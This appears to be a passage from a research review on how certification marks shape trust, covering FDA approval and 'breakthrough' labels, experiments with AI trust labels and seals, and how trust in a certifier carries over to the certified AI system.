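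The CE marking arguably does certify safety for some products. The European Commission's *Feasibility of a consumer safety mark* (2008) argues that where the legal requirements concern safety, a product that legitimately carries the marking is safe, though some manufacturers apply it wrongly. A shopper who infers safety therefore understands what the marking is for and trusts that the system behind it works, while one who infers durability or European origin has misunderstood it. The document dates from the aftermath of a wave of recalls of CE-marked toys in 2007, when the European Parliament asked whether Europe needed a separate safety mark. The Commission advised against one, partly because a second, overlapping mark would confuse people further.

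People also read too much into approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, where mistakes can do more harm. In 2011 the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin surveyed a national sample of 2,944 US adults. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports that 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

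Approval requires evidence that a drug works and that its benefits outweigh its harms, but the benefit may be small, and patients who see only the word "approved" don't learn about reviewers' doubts. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, quote the FDA's review of the sleeping pill ramelteon. After trials with about 3,500 patients, the leader of the review team concluded that the effect was statistically significant but "of marginal clinical significance", and that patients did not seem to notice any benefit. The FDA still approved the drug. It also approved a higher dose of the dementia drug donepezil against the recommendation of its medical and statistical reviewers.

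#### The word "breakthrough"

Since 2012 the FDA has been able to call a drug a "breakthrough therapy" if it treats a serious condition and preliminary evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. The designation speeds up development and review. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* found that two-thirds of approvals for these drugs between 2013 and 2023 rested on trials whose main measure was a surrogate marker, such as tumour shrinkage, used in place of an outcome patients care about, such as living longer.

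Schwartz, Woloshin and two colleagues tested what the word itself does. Live Science's *Doctors to FDA* puts the number of participants at nearly 600 US adults. Each read one of five short descriptions of a lung cancer drug, based on a real FDA press release. The facts-only version explained that the drug met the criteria for the designation but left out the word "breakthrough". Other versions added either "breakthrough" or "promising". Medical Xpress' *Word 'breakthrough' dramatically affects perceptions of a new drug's effectiveness* (2015) gives the results:

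| | Facts only | With "breakthrough" | With "promising" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the drug very or completely effective | 11% | 23% | 25% |
| Rated the evidence strong or extremely strong | 43% | 59% | 63% |

All three groups had the same facts, so the difference must come from the added word. This is a better test than most because it does not depend on participants' guesses about an unfamiliar product. "Promising", which is not an official designation, had as large an effect as "breakthrough", so people may have been responding to the FDA's general enthusiasm rather than to the status it had granted.

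When participants had to choose between a drug described as a breakthrough and one described as meeting the breakthrough criteria, 92% chose the first. The two descriptions were equivalent, so even a very slight preference would have settled the choice, and the 92% could reflect nothing stronger. The FDA told Live Science that its press releases are factual and mention the breakthrough designation only to inform people of it.

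Even experts often make this mistake. Deak (2016), in *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards*, describes a survey by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues that 692 of 1,148 US physicians answered. According to RAPS (2016), a society for regulatory professionals, 70% of respondents wrongly believed that approval requires an effect that is both statistically significant and clinically important. Some 73% wrongly believed that an approved drug must be about as effective as other approved drugs, and 52% that a breakthrough designation requires randomised trials. When choosing between two drugs, 94% preferred the one with the breakthrough designation.

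*Physician perceptions of the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy designation* (Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues, 2022) repeated three of the questions and found that physicians were still more likely than not to misunderstand the designation. Pharmacists did better in *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* (Herink, Johnston and colleagues, 2022). Of the 226 surveyed, 78% answered at least two of three questions about the designation correctly, although only 24% said they were familiar with it. These pharmacists, however, worked in advanced clinical practice, and most had completed postgraduate training.

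The low-effort account could still apply to physicians, who can understand clinical evidence but may lack the time to read it. A doctor who prescribes dozens of drugs will not read the FDA's file on each one, just as a recruiter with 300 applications will not read the screening tool's technical documentation.

### Whether a short explanation corrects the belief

If people read too much into marks only because nobody has told them what the marks cover, a sentence or two of explanation should fix it. Schwartz and Woloshin tested this with drug approvals in the second part of their 2011 study. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one approved because it lowered cholesterol and the other because it reduced heart attacks. Before choosing, one group read that an improvement in a measure such as cholesterol does not always translate into better health. A second group read the same explanation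 plus advice to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks, and a control group read neither. Participants then chose between a new heartburn drug and one that had been on the market for eight years. For this choice, the explanation was that it takes time to establish whether a new drug is safe.

The first explanation was 23 words long and the second was 37, according to Henry (2011) in *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*. With an explanation, the share choosing the drug that reduced heart attacks rose from 59% to 71%, and the share choosing the older heartburn drug rose from 34% to 53%. Adding direct advice made no difference in either case.

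In both cases the 23-word explanation changed the choice of roughly three in ten of the people who would otherwise have picked the other drug (12 of 41 and 19 of 66). That is a good result for such a short text, but most of those people still chose as they would have without it. The trial also measured choices, not beliefs about approval, so some participants may have picked the older heartburn drug while still thinking that the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs.

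In the breakthrough experiment, two other versions of the description explained that the approval was provisional. Among people who read the word "breakthrough" without an explanation, 31% believed the drug had been "proven to save lives". That compares with 16% among those who also read the FDA's own cautious wording, that continued approval "may be contingent" on later studies, and 10% among those whose version said "is" instead of "may be".

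A recent study suggests that telling people about a gap in the evidence affects their decisions more than their confidence. In *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, Cherla surveyed 1,105 US adults in May 2025, showing them a table of the benefits and risks of an FDA-approved lung cancer drug with an invented name. The share who would probably take the drug fell from 67.4% to 57.3% after they read one sentence about such a gap. The largest drop, 14.6 percentage points, came after people read that the drug had only been shown to shrink tumours. The share who felt certain that the drug would work well fell only from 37.1% to 34.5%. Participants answered the same question before and after reading the new information, and no comparison group answered twice without it, so part of the drop may come from people assuming that they were supposed to reconsider.

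Explanations seem to work less well when people hear them long before a decision. In the Spanish banana study, about half the students had heard a 15-minute talk on organic production, certification and the types of label two weeks before they rated the logos. They understood the organic logo better than the other students and found it more credible. The origin logo has no ecological meaning, but they still attributed about as many ecological qualities to bananas carrying it as the other students did. They rated the quality of those bananas slightly lower (2.85 against 3.10 out of 5). The successful explanations in the medicine trials appeared at the point of decision, and each corrected one specific misunderstanding. That may be why they worked better, but the comparison is only suggestive because banana logos and cancer drugs differ in many ways.

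### When relying on the mark is reasonable

Some of this is reasonable, because people often can't check the evidence themselves. A patient can't run a clinical trial. FDA reviewers spend up to a year on the evidence for a drug, and their public reviews typically run to hundreds of pages. In KFF Health News' *Survey Suggests Disconnect Between What Physicians Expect When New Drugs Are Approved*, Kesselheim explains that physicians feel comfortable because "a group of independent experts have reviewed the data". Physicians couldn't repeat that work for every drug they prescribe and still have time to treat patients. An employer choosing a screening tool is in much the same position, because a proper test of accuracy would need thousands of past applications with known outcomes and someone able to analyse them.

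This defence works well for the properties that the experts examined and for modest inferences beyond them, like the recruiter's step from 50% to 60%. But it does not cover mistakes about what the experts examined. The physicians were right to defer to the FDA, but they misunderstood what it had assessed. Checking a product takes months, which excuses users for not doing it, but learning what a mark covers usually takes only minutes. Users can also be excused for not knowing the scope when the certifier keeps it secret, as with the unpublished US framework for testing frontier models, or buries it in a long document.

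Doctors often don't tell patients what a drug's approval covers. According to *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, fewer than half of physicians reported telling patients when a drug's approval rested on a surrogate measure, and at least a third did not consider this relevant. A recruiter who sees a certificate in a vendor's brochure and tells applicants only that the tool is "certified" would likewise be leaving out what the certificate covers.

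### How far the comparison with AI holds

People depend on marks for medicines because the quality of a medicine is hidden and the standards behind the marks are technical, and the same is true of AI systems. The word "reliability" on the Swiss label can mislead in the same way as "breakthrough". The Oreo experiment suggests that printing an accuracy figure next to the mark may not be enough, since users might well judge "85% accurate" more favourably beside a badge than without one.

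Unlike patients on a cholesterol drug, who cannot feel whether it is preventing a heart attack, users of an AI system see its outputs again and again. Someone who asks a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas, for example, learns within seconds whether each one works. That experience can quickly outweigh a mark. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that a tool is right 80% or 95% of the time, and then sees ten correct answers in a row. The chance of this is about 11% with the weaker tool (0.8¹⁰) and about 60% with the better one (0.95¹⁰), so the probability that the user has the better tool rises from 50% to about 85%. The data-protection mark in the earlier example raised the chance of accuracy only to 60%. In an experiment by Tausch and colleagues with 520 people and an imaginary investment adviser, a certificate had almost no effect on trust, while news that the investment had succeeded or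 failed changed it substantially.

Seeing a tool's outputs helps only if the user can tell whether the outputs are right. The job applicant sees only her own rejection and has nothing to compare it with. The recruiter sees hundreds of outputs, but he never finds out how the people he turned away would have performed, so a tool that wrongly rejects good candidates could look excellent to him for years. The older evidence probably applies fairly directly to uses like these, and much less to the spreadsheet formulas.

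The other difference is that AI systems change after their assessment while cookies and pills do not, so there was no reason for the food and medicine experiments to test whether people thought a mark applied to a later version. WebTrust is the closest older case. According to the Journal of Accountancy, web pages could change daily or even hourly, so the accountant had to re-examine a site about every 90 days and could have the seal removed if the company no longer met the criteria. By comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 auditors return once a year.

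The user's experience also becomes less useful when the vendor replaces the model, because the ten correct answers came from the old version and are weak evidence about the new one. Users who trust the tool because of a mark and those who trust it because of its good record would then both be relying on evidence about a system that is no longer running, and they might not notice until errors appeared.

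## Whether a mark raises stated trust in an AI system

Since 2023, several research groups have compared people's stated trust in AI systems with and without a certification mark, and their results conflict. In one experiment, a label raised trust ratings by more than two-fifths of the scale, while in others people rated marked and unmarked systems almost identically. A label can probably raise trust in a system that people know only from a description, but by less than the largest figures suggest.

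### Experiments in which trust rose

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, ran one of the earliest studies, using the Swiss Digital Trust Label. A market research agency recruited people to match the Swiss population in age and gender, and 302 of them passed a check for careless answers. Each participant picked one high-stakes scenario (a medical diagnosis, a loan or a job application) and one low-stakes scenario (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI in each scenario and how willing they would be to use it. After learning about the label and answering questions about it, they rated the same two systems again, knowing that each had received the label.

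| Average rating (0 to 100) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

All four changes were statistically significant. Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes (Hedges' g, a difference expressed in standard deviations) of 0.27 to 0.51, which they call small to medium. These figures match the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual participants' changes. Most experiments compare separate groups and divide by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves, which was much larger here. For high-stakes trust, the standard deviation was 30.8 points for the initial ratings and 17.9 for the changes. Dividing by the standard deviation of the ratings gives the four Swiss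 effects values between 0.18 and 0.30, all small.

The increase also varied between scenarios. Among the 66 people who chose the hiring tool, willingness to use it rose from 36 to 64. Those two figures are probably medians, since the average rise across all the high-stakes scenarios was only 8.4 points. For price comparison, willingness rose from 75 to 80.

Comparing separate groups is cleaner because nobody sees both versions. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked 128 people to imagine applying to a company whose AI tool, MyJob, would decide whether to invite them to an interview. Half saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of its meaning, and the other half saw no label.

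Everyone then answered questions about two kinds of trust on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust is a judgement of the system's competence, measured by items such as "MyJob is competent". Affective trust is closer to a feeling that the system means well and keeps to good principles, measured by items such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". A second experiment, with 232 people, added a third group whose label also listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an expert group drew up for the European Commission, including transparency and accountability.

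| Gain over no label (points on a seven-point scale) | Study 1, simple label | Study 2, simple label | Study 2, label with seven principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 0.84 | 1.53 | 1.97 |
| Cognitive trust | 0.95 | 2.06 | 2.63 |
| Intention to use | 1.10 | 2.21 | 2.46 |

A seven-point scale spans six points, so the gains in trust in study 1 were 14% and 16% of its range, compared with 9% and 7% in the Swiss survey. In both studies, the gain in trust could statistically account for the gain in intention to use. But participants answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who likes MyJob will tend to rate it highly on everything, which weakens the evidence that greater trust led to greater intention to use.

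De Almeida and colleagues expected the label to act mainly on cognitive trust, since a certificate is about competence and procedure. In study 1, the gains in cognitive and affective trust did not differ significantly, but in study 2 cognitive trust rose more. The rise in affective trust may be partly reasonable, because a certificate is some evidence that a vendor keeps to principles. But it gives an applicant little reason to think that software cares about her well-being, so some of the rise looks like a halo effect.

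The longer label, which listed seven principles, added 0.41 points of affective trust and 0.55 points of cognitive trust compared with the simple label, although the description of MyJob was the same. It gave people more information than two words and a logo, because it named the topics the certifier had looked at, but it included no results. People who read it rated the tool as more competent on average, even though they could not learn from it how often MyJob turns away qualified applicants. A vendor could get the same benefit by redesigning its badge, without improving the tool or having it assessed again.

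De Almeida and colleagues conclude that comprehensive information on a label is important for building trust, and they treat higher trust as a good result. Whether it is good depends on how accurate MyJob is, and participants learned nothing about that. The label made people's trust more accurate if they had been too suspicious of a good tool, but less accurate if the tool was poor. The experiment can't show which happened because it tested a single system of unknown quality.

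### Experiments in which trust hardly moved

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants understood seals for formal verification the least but wanted verification the most. Formal verification mathematically proves that software has a stated property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried.

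Tausch and colleagues, whose team included the seal study's first author, found that trust in their imaginary investment adviser barely differed between three versions: an AI with no assurance, one that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, and one with a mathematical proof that it took the customer's investment preferences into account. They had predicted that trust would rise in that order. The only clear difference was in how well people thought they understood the adviser.

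In most of this research, participants read about a system but never use it. In *Explained or Certified?* (Szymczyk, Szczuka and colleagues, 2025), 436 participants used an AI guide that recommended breakfasts to suit their tastes and dietary restrictions. Each saw an explanation of how the guide worked, a seal, both or neither. OwnYourAI's online summary of the experiment gives average trust as 3.86 with the seal alone and 3.89 with neither. The explanation raised scores on an 11-point test of how the system worked by 0.62 points, but it didn't raise trust either.

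A small sample can't explain that result. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 109 people, and the figures rule out, with 95% confidence, a gain from the seal of more than about 0.16 points, or a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The Swiss survey found gains in trust of 0.27 and 0.30 standard deviations, so any gain from the breakfast seal was smaller than even those small effects.

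A Belgian experiment from 2023 tested a similar message without a seal. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys and experiments on public attitudes, reports that Kleizen and colleagues gave citizens general information about ethical AI in government. The information had little effect on citizens' trust or their support for the policy. Their existing privacy concerns and trust in government or in AI predicted their answers better.

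#### "Trustworthy" or "reliable"

*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) also reported a null result, but it is less relevant than it first appears because the study compared two words that a label might use. Each of the 478 participants read a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", attributed to AI experts. They then read three short stories, which used the same word throughout, about AI that helps with route planning, parking and steering.

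The choice of word made no significant difference to whom people blamed when something went wrong, how confident they would feel using the AI, or their general trust. "Trustworthy" scored higher on two of eight further questions about acceptance. People thought the technology would be easier to learn (p = 0.048) and agreed more that it cares about their well-being (p = 0.003). The first result could easily be chance, because thirteen comparisons would produce about 0.65 false positives on average at the usual threshold. The second is harder to attribute to chance, but the definition of trustworthy AI had mentioned caring about ethical norms, so participants may have repeated what they had read, as Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge.

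Every participant saw the AI described with one of the two words, so both words may have raised trust by the same amount. Because of this, and because no certifier was involved, the experiment provides little evidence about whether marks raise trust. It does suggest that if a certifier printed "reliable" instead of "trustworthy", general trust would not fall and people would be less likely to think a parking assistant cares about them.

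### Why the results differ

One suspect is the before-and-after design. Between the two sets of ratings, the Swiss survey asked people whether they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label, and 71% said yes. Anyone who has just said yes will feel some pressure to give a higher rating a minute later. No comparison group rated the systems twice without hearing about a label, the same gap as in Cherla's survey on cancer drugs. Some of the nine points may therefore come from the questionnaire. (The foundation that owns the label also paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the representative sample, though the researchers designed and analysed the study independently.)

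But this can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because de Almeida and colleagues compared separate groups and found larger gains. Participants in such an experiment can still guess what the researchers hope to find, especially if they're asked whether they trust MyJob right after reading that experts checked it against criteria for trustworthy AI. The problem with this explanation is that people with the certified investment adviser could have guessed just as easily, and their ratings didn't change.

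#### Who took part

The first two MyJob studies recruited participants through social media and direct messages. Their average age was about 28, most lived in Germany, and close to half were students. Some of them may well have known the researchers and wanted to help.

The results suggest that the choice of participants mattered. Both studies used the same simple label, tool and questions, yet the label's effect roughly doubled, from 0.84 to 1.53 points for affective trust and from 0.95 to 2.06 for cognitive trust. The confidence intervals don't overlap (0.52 to 1.38 against 1.75 to 2.36 for cognitive trust), so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the difference in participants is the main remaining one. In a third experiment, with 846 participants selected to resemble the UK population, the label with seven principles raised affective trust by 0.94 points and cognitive trust by 0.79,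 less than half its effect in study 2. Labels therefore raised trust outside the convenience samples too, but at least one of those samples probably exaggerated the effect.

A gain of 0.8 or 0.9 points in a sample of that size and quality is hard to dismiss. It is about two-thirds to four-fifths of a standard deviation, several times the largest effect consistent with the breakfast experiment. Something besides sampling error must explain why some experiments found an effect and others didn't.

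#### Familiar seals and explained seals

A seal might not raise trust if users don't recognise it. Tausch and colleagues mention a 2008 study by Kim and colleagues that found no effect of labels on trust, possibly because participants did not know or understand the label. OwnYourAI also lists the newness of the seal among the possible reasons for the null result with the breakfast guide. In contrast, *Third-Party Certification as an Online Point-of-Purchase Strategy*, an experiment with 209 US students, found that a well-known privacy seal raised initial trust in an unfamiliar shop's website.

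The MyJob label produced the largest gains in trust, even though the researchers had designed it for the experiment, so no participant could have known it beforehand. Familiarity may help, but a mark can evidently raise trust without it.

The MyJob participants read that a foundation specialising in AI trustworthiness had awarded the label, and that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria from the European Commission's expert group. The Swiss participants also learned about the label before they rated the systems again. These experiments therefore measured the combined effect of a badge and a paragraph of favourable text, and the effect of the badge alone is unknown. De Almeida and colleagues also did not check whether participants had noticed or understood the label.

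A badge could raise trust much less in everyday use than in the experiments. When a badge appears beside the upload button, a job applicant will usually see no paragraph about a foundation and its experts, and no researcher will ask her to read one. If she never looks at the badge, the gain in trust could be zero.

Even a good explanation does not guarantee that a mark raises trust. Participants in the investment experiment were also told that a reliable agency had certified their adviser, but this did not raise their trust. The reason may be that people worry about bias when software judges their job application but not when they invest an inheritance. That would not explain the result in the other group, where the proof concerned the customer's own investment preferences, which an investor should care about, and did no better.

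Using a system may also weaken the effect of its mark. People could judge the breakfast guide's recommendations for themselves. Someone with a nut allergy, for example, could tell without a seal that almond porridge was a bad suggestion. This would fit the effect of good or bad investment news on trust in the adviser. The idea is still a guess, because people used a working system in only one seal experiment, and that system was trivial.

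### The trust tipping point

Research on websites suggests a more general explanation for why seals sometimes work and sometimes don't. *Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point* (Adam, Niehage and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the effect depends on how trustworthy the website already looks. In a randomised online experiment with 240 people, a seal made a website seem more trustworthy if the site's trustworthiness without the seal was below a certain level, which the paper calls the trust tipping point. Above that level, the seal had no significant effect.

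Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, found the same pattern in a second online experiment with 191 people and a field experiment with 306. In the field experiment, seals also did not increase registrations above the tipping point. They reason that people are "cognitive misers", who use no more mental effort than they need to, so visitors to a shabby, unknown shop look for a reason to trust it and find the seal, while visitors to a polished site already feel safe enough and don't bother with it.

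According to Tausch and colleagues, Wischnewski and colleagues explained their own null result by supposing that participants already trusted the AI systems enough. This explanation would also fit the breakfast guide, which few people have much reason to fear, and the Swiss hiring tool, where willingness to use it started at only 36 out of 100 and rose by a large amount.

The rest of the Swiss data supports a tipping point less well. Trust rose more in the high-stakes scenarios, where it began at 49 out of 100, than in the low-stakes ones, where it began at 67. But trust still rose by 6.6 points in the low-stakes scenarios, and it should have stayed flat there unless the tipping point is very high. A simpler explanation for the difference is that people who start at 67 have less room to move up the scale than people who start at 49. The gain was 18% of the remaining room in the high-stakes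 scenarios (9.1 out of 50.6 points) and 20% in the low-stakes ones (6.6 out of 33.3), so the label worked about equally well in both relative to what was possible.

The UK experiment supports the same conclusion, since the label's effect on trust did not depend on whether the AI judged job applications or recommended music. The investment adviser result is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because people would have to have trusted software that was about to invest their inheritance so much from the start that the certificate made no difference.

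Nobody has established the tipping point for AI systems, the level of trust above which a mark no longer raises it. Until somebody does, researchers can explain any null result by saying that trust was already above that level, and any positive result by saying that it was below. A fair test would measure trust in a range of unmarked systems, use those ratings to predict which systems a mark would help, and then show the systems with the mark to new participants. The experiments on websites came close to this, but researchers can vary a website's look more easily than a person's opinion of AI.

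If the tipping point does hold for AI, marks will raise trust most in the systems that people trust least. That would help a vendor with an accurate screening tool that applicants avoid only because they don't know the company, but it would equally help a vendor whose tool people distrust for good reason. Suppose applicants rate their trust in both tools at 40 out of 100, and a data-protection mark raises both ratings to 55. If the first tool deserves 80 and the second deserves 30, the mark narrows the gap between actual and deserved trust from 40 points to 25 for the first but widens it from 10 to 25 for the second. Both tools could have earned the mark legitimately, because the data-protection assessment doesn't test how well they rank applicants.

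### What people thought a label could settle

Before the Swiss survey, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people who did not work with AI, including students, a waitress, a bike messenger and a retired teacher, for 60 to 90 minutes each. When it came to AI, they worried mainly about whether outsiders could steal or misuse their data, how companies stored it, and whether it reached third parties without their knowledge. They thought the label addressed these worries well, and they saw its security and data protection criteria as the minimum a system must meet before they would consider using it.

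The interviewees did not think the label dealt with performance. One suggested requiring the AI to have been right 99% of the time, "rather than 80%". Some warned that a label without a measure of accuracy could lead to "blind trust", and they wanted performance figures to help them decide when to believe the system. This is close to the distinction between trust in a system as a whole and trust in particular outputs. Although 81% of survey participants preferred an AI with a label, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. Another 21% said it did not, and the rest couldn't say.

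Scharowski and colleagues recommend that labels include performance indicators or appear alongside them. The interviewees recognised that the label covers data better than accuracy, but they had an hour or more of conversation to work this out.

The interviewees had more trouble with the names of the criteria. When they compared what they had expected each heading to mean with its definition, the two matched for 11 of the 12 people on security, 9 on data protection, 8 on reliability and only 2 on "fair user interaction". One interviewee called the headings "beautiful words, but all blah blah blah". The survey participants rated the importance of fair user interaction at 81 out of 100, above reliability at 77. If they understood the phrase no better than the interviewees had, many of them were giving a high rating to something the label does not cover.

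Users' expectations also differ from those of specialists. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. The lay users viewed certification more favourably. The experts wanted certifiers to recheck a system after every update, while the lay users preferred yearly checks. With yearly checks, a replacement model could run for months before a certifier examined it.

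What people say about a label in an interview may not match how they rate a labelled system. The Swiss survey had only one question about trust, "how much would you trust the AI in the scenario presented?", so respondents would have given a higher rating whether they felt their data was safer or expected better decisions. According to a study that Scharowski and colleagues cite, single questions can detect changes in trust about as well as longer questionnaires, but they cannot show which aspect of trust changed.

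The MyJob experiments asked about competence separately, and competence ratings rose about as much as the other ratings, or more. Their label came with a broader claim than data protection, and their participants were from different countries, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that people may rate a tool as more competent when they see a label, even if they would agree that the label proves nothing about the tool's accuracy.

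## How trust in the certifier carries over to the system

A job applicant who can't judge how often a screening tool is wrong may still come to trust it if its badge carries the name of her country's employment ministry and she trusts the ministry. Researchers call this trust transfer. *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction of Hypertext Links* (Stewart and Zhang, 2002) defines it as basing one's initial trust in an unknown party on its relationship with another source of trust, such as a well-known organisation. Trust transfer would explain why the seals that Wischnewski and colleagues tested generally had no effect on trust but raised it among people who trusted the issuer.

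### How trust passes between organisations

Stewart and Zhang attribute this transfer of trust to how people form impressions of groups. If two organisations seem to work together and resemble each other, people treat them as a group and tend to assume that what is true of one is true of the other. Stewart makes the same argument about links between websites in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, and adds that some of the trust people have in traditional shops can carry over to an online shop.

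In a pretest by Stewart and Zhang, 114 people did a shopping task with two websites, one from a computing magazine that people tended to trust and one from an unknown laptop seller. When a link connected the sites, people thought the companies interacted more, especially if the link was labeled "partner" rather than "advertiser". The more interaction people perceived, the more they trusted the seller, though the relationship was weak (a coefficient of 0.21). Perceived similarity between the companies made no significant difference.

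Trust transfers more easily between organisations that seem close. If this also applies to certification marks, users might trust a mark more when the certifier seems close to the vendor, even though a certifier's verdict is worth more when it is independent. For example, they might trust a tool labelled "official partner of the employment ministry" more than one labelled "tested by the employment ministry", although a partnership need not involve any testing.

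Sometimes no trust carries over. *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals*, a study of initial trust in web businesses, reports in its title that such seals were ineffective. One possible reason is that shoppers have no trust to transfer from an issuer they have never heard of. But the people who saw the MyJob label didn't know its issuer either, and they may have transferred their general trust in foundations and experts. A vendor could exploit this by setting up its own foundation.

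### When relying on a certifier is sound

Schlicker and colleagues call a certifier's verdict a secondary cue, because it doesn't come from the system itself. Relying on it is sound only if the certifier is competent and independent, has enough access to the system, and has something to lose by being wrong.

The certifier's competence has to match the property being certified. A body with thirty years' experience in payment security may employ nobody who can test whether a tool ranks applicants well. Independence means the certifier doesn't gain from a favourable verdict, which is hard to arrange when vendors pay for their own assessments.

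The certifier's access to information about the system is easy to overlook. Schlicker and colleagues describe a certifier that receives only an accuracy figure from the system's designer, with no other measures of performance. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 100 of them qualified, and the screening tool accepts 40 of the qualified applicants and 20 of the others. It has made 80 mistakes, so its accuracy is 92%, but it has rejected 60 of the 100 qualified applicants. Even a competent and honest certifier could easily approve the tool if it saw only the accuracy figure. A vendor may also supply false data, as Volkswagen did in the emissions scandal.

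Even a good certifier may apply different standards than the user would. It might call a tool fair because men and women with the same qualifications have the same chance of acceptance, while an applicant wants to know whether the tool correctly interprets her foreign diploma. Schlicker and colleagues point out that if she assumes the certifier shares her standards, she may wrongly conclude that the system is trustworthy for her.

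Users can observe very little of this. They usually see the certifier's name, and can find out with some effort who owns it and whether it is accredited. They would need its report, or at least its procedures, to learn what the certifier had access to. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, some interviewees wanted access to the certification framework to check whether it worked as they imagined. Another interviewee thought that most people "probably don't care" about properly understanding the system.

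The second view fits Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a study for the British government in which 35 people each took part in two focus groups. Participants wanted the certifier to be independent and expert, and cared more about who it was than about how it worked. Many compared AI certification with the stamp of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. They weren't sure how the FCA evaluates firms, but in most cases they considered its stamp sufficient. Participants were more hesitant about risky uses, and many of the less digitally confident said they would not trust even a certified self-driving car.

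### Which certifiers people prefer

Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, tested how much the certifier's identity matters when the standard stays the same. They assigned each of 404 people in the UK to one of four certifiers: the government, a non-governmental organisation, a commercial third party, or the company itself declaring that it met the standard. All participants read that the certifier would test AI against the same international standards from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they would approve of that certifier for eight uses of AI, two in each of four domains.

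| Average approval (1 to 7) | Government | NGO | Commercial third party | Self-declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social (housing, pensions) | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Safety (policing, safety cameras) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Health (medical images, disease outbreaks) | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Finance (mortgages, insurance) | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| All eight uses | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

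Overall, people approved of the government significantly more than of the two for-profit certifiers, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Approval of the NGO did not differ significantly from approval of any of the others. When Blösser and Weihrauch combined the groups, the two non-profit certifiers scored higher than the two for-profit ones (4.63 against 4.18).

The government's lead was significant only in safety and health. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest this is because people in the UK are used to state regulators in those domains. People may still care who the certifier is in housing and pensions, where the gap between the government and the commercial certifier was roughly half a point. With about 100 people per certifier, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

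Some of these preferences are hard to justify by the certifier's independence. Before presenting their results, Blösser and Weihrauch noted that the government has a conflict of interest when it certifies AI for policing, and that people might prefer an outside body. Yet for a system that decides how many police to send to an area, the government scored 5.18, one of its highest ratings, while the commercial certifier scored 4.15. People may have been thinking about who has authority over the police rather than who could criticise them.

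The equal scores for commercial certification and self-declaration are also surprising, since only the first involves an outsider. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference. Participants may instead have thought that a for-profit auditor would be no stricter than the company itself.

The experiment measured approval of certifiers, not trust in AI systems, so it can't show that trust transferred from one to the other. It found that people start out preferring some certifiers to others even when the standard is identical. This preference may be reasonable, because one certifier can apply a standard more carefully than another, but participants had no information about how carefully each one would apply it.

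### Separating the certifier from everything else

If people trust a government certificate with yearly checks more than a company's certificate based on a single check, the reason could be the certifier, the checks or both. A conjoint study separates these influences by asking people to judge many certificates in which researchers vary each attribute independently.

The smallest version has two attributes with two options each. Suppose people rate their trust in a tool from 0 to 100 under four different certificates, with these invented results:

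| | Checked every year | Checked once |
|---|---|---|
| Government certifier | 70 | 62 |
| Company certifies itself | 48 | 40 |

Government certificates average 66 points and self-certificates 44, a difference of 22. Certificates with yearly checks average 59 and those with a single check 51, a difference of 8. The certifier's share of the total difference is 22 ÷ (22 + 8), or 73%, which researchers call its relative importance. Five attributes with three options each would make 243 packages, too many for anyone to judge, so researchers show a balanced selection and estimate the effects statistically.

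Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, ran two conjoint experiments with 203 participants in Germany, covering high-risk and low-risk uses of AI. Who certified the AI affected how trustworthy participants thought it was more than any other factor. The frequency and criteria of certification had a moderate influence, while self-certification and a code of conduct had almost none. These results are about the AI itself, unlike Blösser and Weihrauch's approval ratings, so they come closer to showing that trust in the certifier carries over to the system.

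Relative importance depends on the options that researchers offer. In the invented example, replacing "checked once" with "last checked nine years ago" would probably make frequency look more important, even if people cared about it no more. The finding that the certifier matters most therefore applies to the certificates in the study and may not apply to others.

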